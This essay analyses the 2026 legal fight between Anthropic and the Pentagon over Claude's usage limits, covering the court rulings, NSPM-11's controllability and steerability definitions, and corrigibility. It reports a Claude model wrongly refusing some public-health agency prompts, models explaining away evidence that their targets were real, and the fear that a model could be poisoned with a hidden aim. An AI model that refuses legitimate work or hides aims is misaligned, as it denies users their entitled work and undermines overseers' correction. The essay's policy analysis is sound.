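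OpenAI also planned to run the models in the cloud with its own safety systems. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater". That seems too dismissive, because a filter can stop a request that a contract only forbids. But outsiders cannot tell what the filters would block.

According to press reports, xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard for classified work in February, and Google agreed in April to let the government use its AI models for any lawful purpose. Google's contract reportedly discouraged mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave the company no veto over lawful operations.

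### Two courts, two answers

The two laws send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic brought two cases:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in San Francisco | Temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order and one designation |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | District court in San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
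| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Anthropic presented evidence that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model already on the department's systems. To change the model, Anthropic would have to train a new one, which the Pentagon would test before using. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically.

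The government did not rebut this. It dropped its argument that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version of Claude. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Judge Rita Lin concluded that the government's remaining justification was its distrust of Anthropic, based mainly on the company's public criticism, and that the measures were unlawful retaliation for speech.

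The judges in Washington gave more weight to the needs of the military. In April they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) reports that the September majority held the secretary responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", quoted in Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

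The courts therefore disagreed partly about what counts as a supply chain risk. Lin looked for a reason to expect secret sabotage and found none. The majority in Washington thought restrictions that a supplier openly insisted on could be enough. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words point to different threats.

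On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to hear it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of 5 December there was no known decision. In the meantime, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems, but the San Francisco ruling protects Anthropic from the wider federal ban and the boycott by contractors.

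The government has not consistently treated Anthropic as a danger. According to news reports cited by the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using the company's Mythos model by April.

### Who should have the last word

For the Pentagon, control mainly means command by officers who answer to elected leaders. A supplier's executives do not answer to those leaders, but if they decide which lawful operations their product may support, they have some power over a war without being responsible for the result. Such restrictions also make planning harder. If a system combines models from five suppliers, officers have to satisfy five sets of rules and may have to decide during a battle what counts as "lethal autonomous warfare".

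Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception. A crew defending a ship from a missile could not wait for that call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted an operational role beyond its usage limits, but granting exceptions by telephone comes close to an operational role. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that reserving control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

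Anthropic's argument about weapons mostly concerns reliability. Neither a lawful order nor a commander's authority makes a machine less likely to make a terrible mistake. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". He also accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July support its concern, because Claude models explained away evidence that their targets were real. But the incidents also show that a developer can misjudge its own models.

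Anthropic's objection to surveillance is more political. The company argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so limiting the Pentagon to lawful uses would not protect people enough. Better models could remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but they would strengthen the objection to surveillance. The Pentagon can fairly reply that Congress should decide what the law permits, though Anthropic can answer that a company does not have to sell its product for every use Congress has not yet prohibited.

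The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from another company, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but it does not justify stopping a company that sells the Army boots from using Claude.

### Is a model that refuses less controllable?

The restrictions in dispute were contract terms. Unlike training a model to refuse certain requests, contract terms do not change how the model behaves. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests malice, but the incident showed that safeguards against misuse can obstruct legitimate work.

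Even rare refusals can matter in a long operation. If a model wrongly refuses one lawful step in 1,000, and an operation has 500 steps, the chance of at least one wrong refusal is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39, or 39 per cent,

assuming the refusals are independent. Katsas's worry is therefore reasonable for models trained to refuse. How much harm a refusal does depends on whether it is safe to wait. An analyst can usually ask a colleague to check a refused request, but a ship's crew may have only seconds.

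A model that never refuses will carry out mistaken orders and orders from an intruder using an officer's account. Armed forces expect soldiers to refuse clearly unlawful orders. Refusals like those of Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, which gave the operator a reason, can improve control because people know when to expect them and who can overrule them. An unexplained refusal that nobody has seen in testing reduces control.

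A model can also refuse a task without resisting correction. For example, it could decline to choose a target and still let people retrain it or switch it off. But Soares and colleagues defined corrigibility in terms of a system's creators, and in this dispute the creator and the user wanted different things. A model that accepted any correction by Anthropic could still alarm the Pentagon, which feared what the company might train into the next version. If the model instead accepted any correction by the Pentagon, officials could remove the refusals that Anthropic thought necessary. The 2015 theory explains why a machine should accept correction but does not resolve disagreements over who should correct it.

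The Pentagon's fear of a poisoned model also deserves more attention than the case against Anthropic does. Lin relied on unrebutted evidence about the department's testing, but tests cannot yet rule out a hidden aim in any model, including those from companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms. This is a good reason to fund better ways of inspecting all models.

### NSPM-11 and its definitions

Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, turned part of the Pentagon's position into general policy without naming Anthropic. The White House ordered a rewrite of the weapons directive and told national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with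 companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

The rule applies to what suppliers can do, regardless of their intent. According to the evidence in the San Francisco case, Anthropic already met its technical part because it could not access the models on Pentagon systems. A company that runs a model in its own cloud might find it harder to comply, even if it has agreed to allow every lawful use. It is less clear whether a usage restriction in a contract counts as an ability to prevent use.

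The rule has a sensible reason, since an unexpected update could break a system during an operation. But a supplier may be the first to discover a dangerous flaw, because it sees how the model behaves for other customers. It could still warn the government and offer a replacement, but officials would have to act on the warning. The version of Claude for national security users records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, so they are of little use unless officials check them.

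Under the memorandum, a system has "controllability" if people can monitor its operation and results and correct it when necessary, which is close to Sheridan's supervisory control. The definition does not specify how quickly people must be able to act or whether the machine must cooperate. Both a corrigible system and an uncooperative one behind strong enough barriers could therefore meet it.

A system has "steerability" if people can shape its "internal behavior" so that it pursues the objectives they choose. This is closer to alignment, because it concerns what a system pursues, not only whether people can stop it. But the definition takes the objectives as given. Wiener and Russell worried that people would give a machine the wrong objectives, which a highly steerable model would pursue as readily as the right ones. The phrase "internal behavior" is also unclear. It could refer to ordinary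 training or to interpretability techniques that change a model's internal activity while it runs.

There is little evidence of where these definitions came from. The memorandum cites a statute for its definition of AI but no source for "controllability" or "steerability". Its definitions of reliability and robustness nearly repeat those in a 2023 risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which took them from an international standard. Controllability and steerability have no equally clear source. Anthropic has long described its aim as building "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" AI, and the White House's AI plan of July 2025 called for research on interpretability and control. The drafters may have known both, but similar wording does not show that the definitions came from alignment research.

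NSPM-11 could create a clearer link through funding, because it directs agencies to prioritise research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum emphasised "the right things" about testing, steerability and controllability. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the memorandum of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. The two judgements are compatible, since an agency could control a surveillance system well and still use it to invade people's privacy.

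### Planning for more advanced AI

In the defence authorization act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress had already directed the Pentagon to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must propose how the Pentagon should evaluate, adopt and govern AI more advanced than any existing system, including artificial general intelligence, and how it should reduce the risks. It must also forecast which technologies could lead to such systems and assess what rival countries are doing.

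This mandate is closer to the concerns of alignment research than the weapons directive, which deals with particular weapons that developers propose. The committee could ask whether a future system would resist correction, but the broad terms "governance" and "risk mitigation" would also let it focus on security and procurement instead. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027. To make useful forecasts, the committee will need information from the companies that build the most advanced models, one of which the Pentagon still designated a supply chain risk in December 2026.
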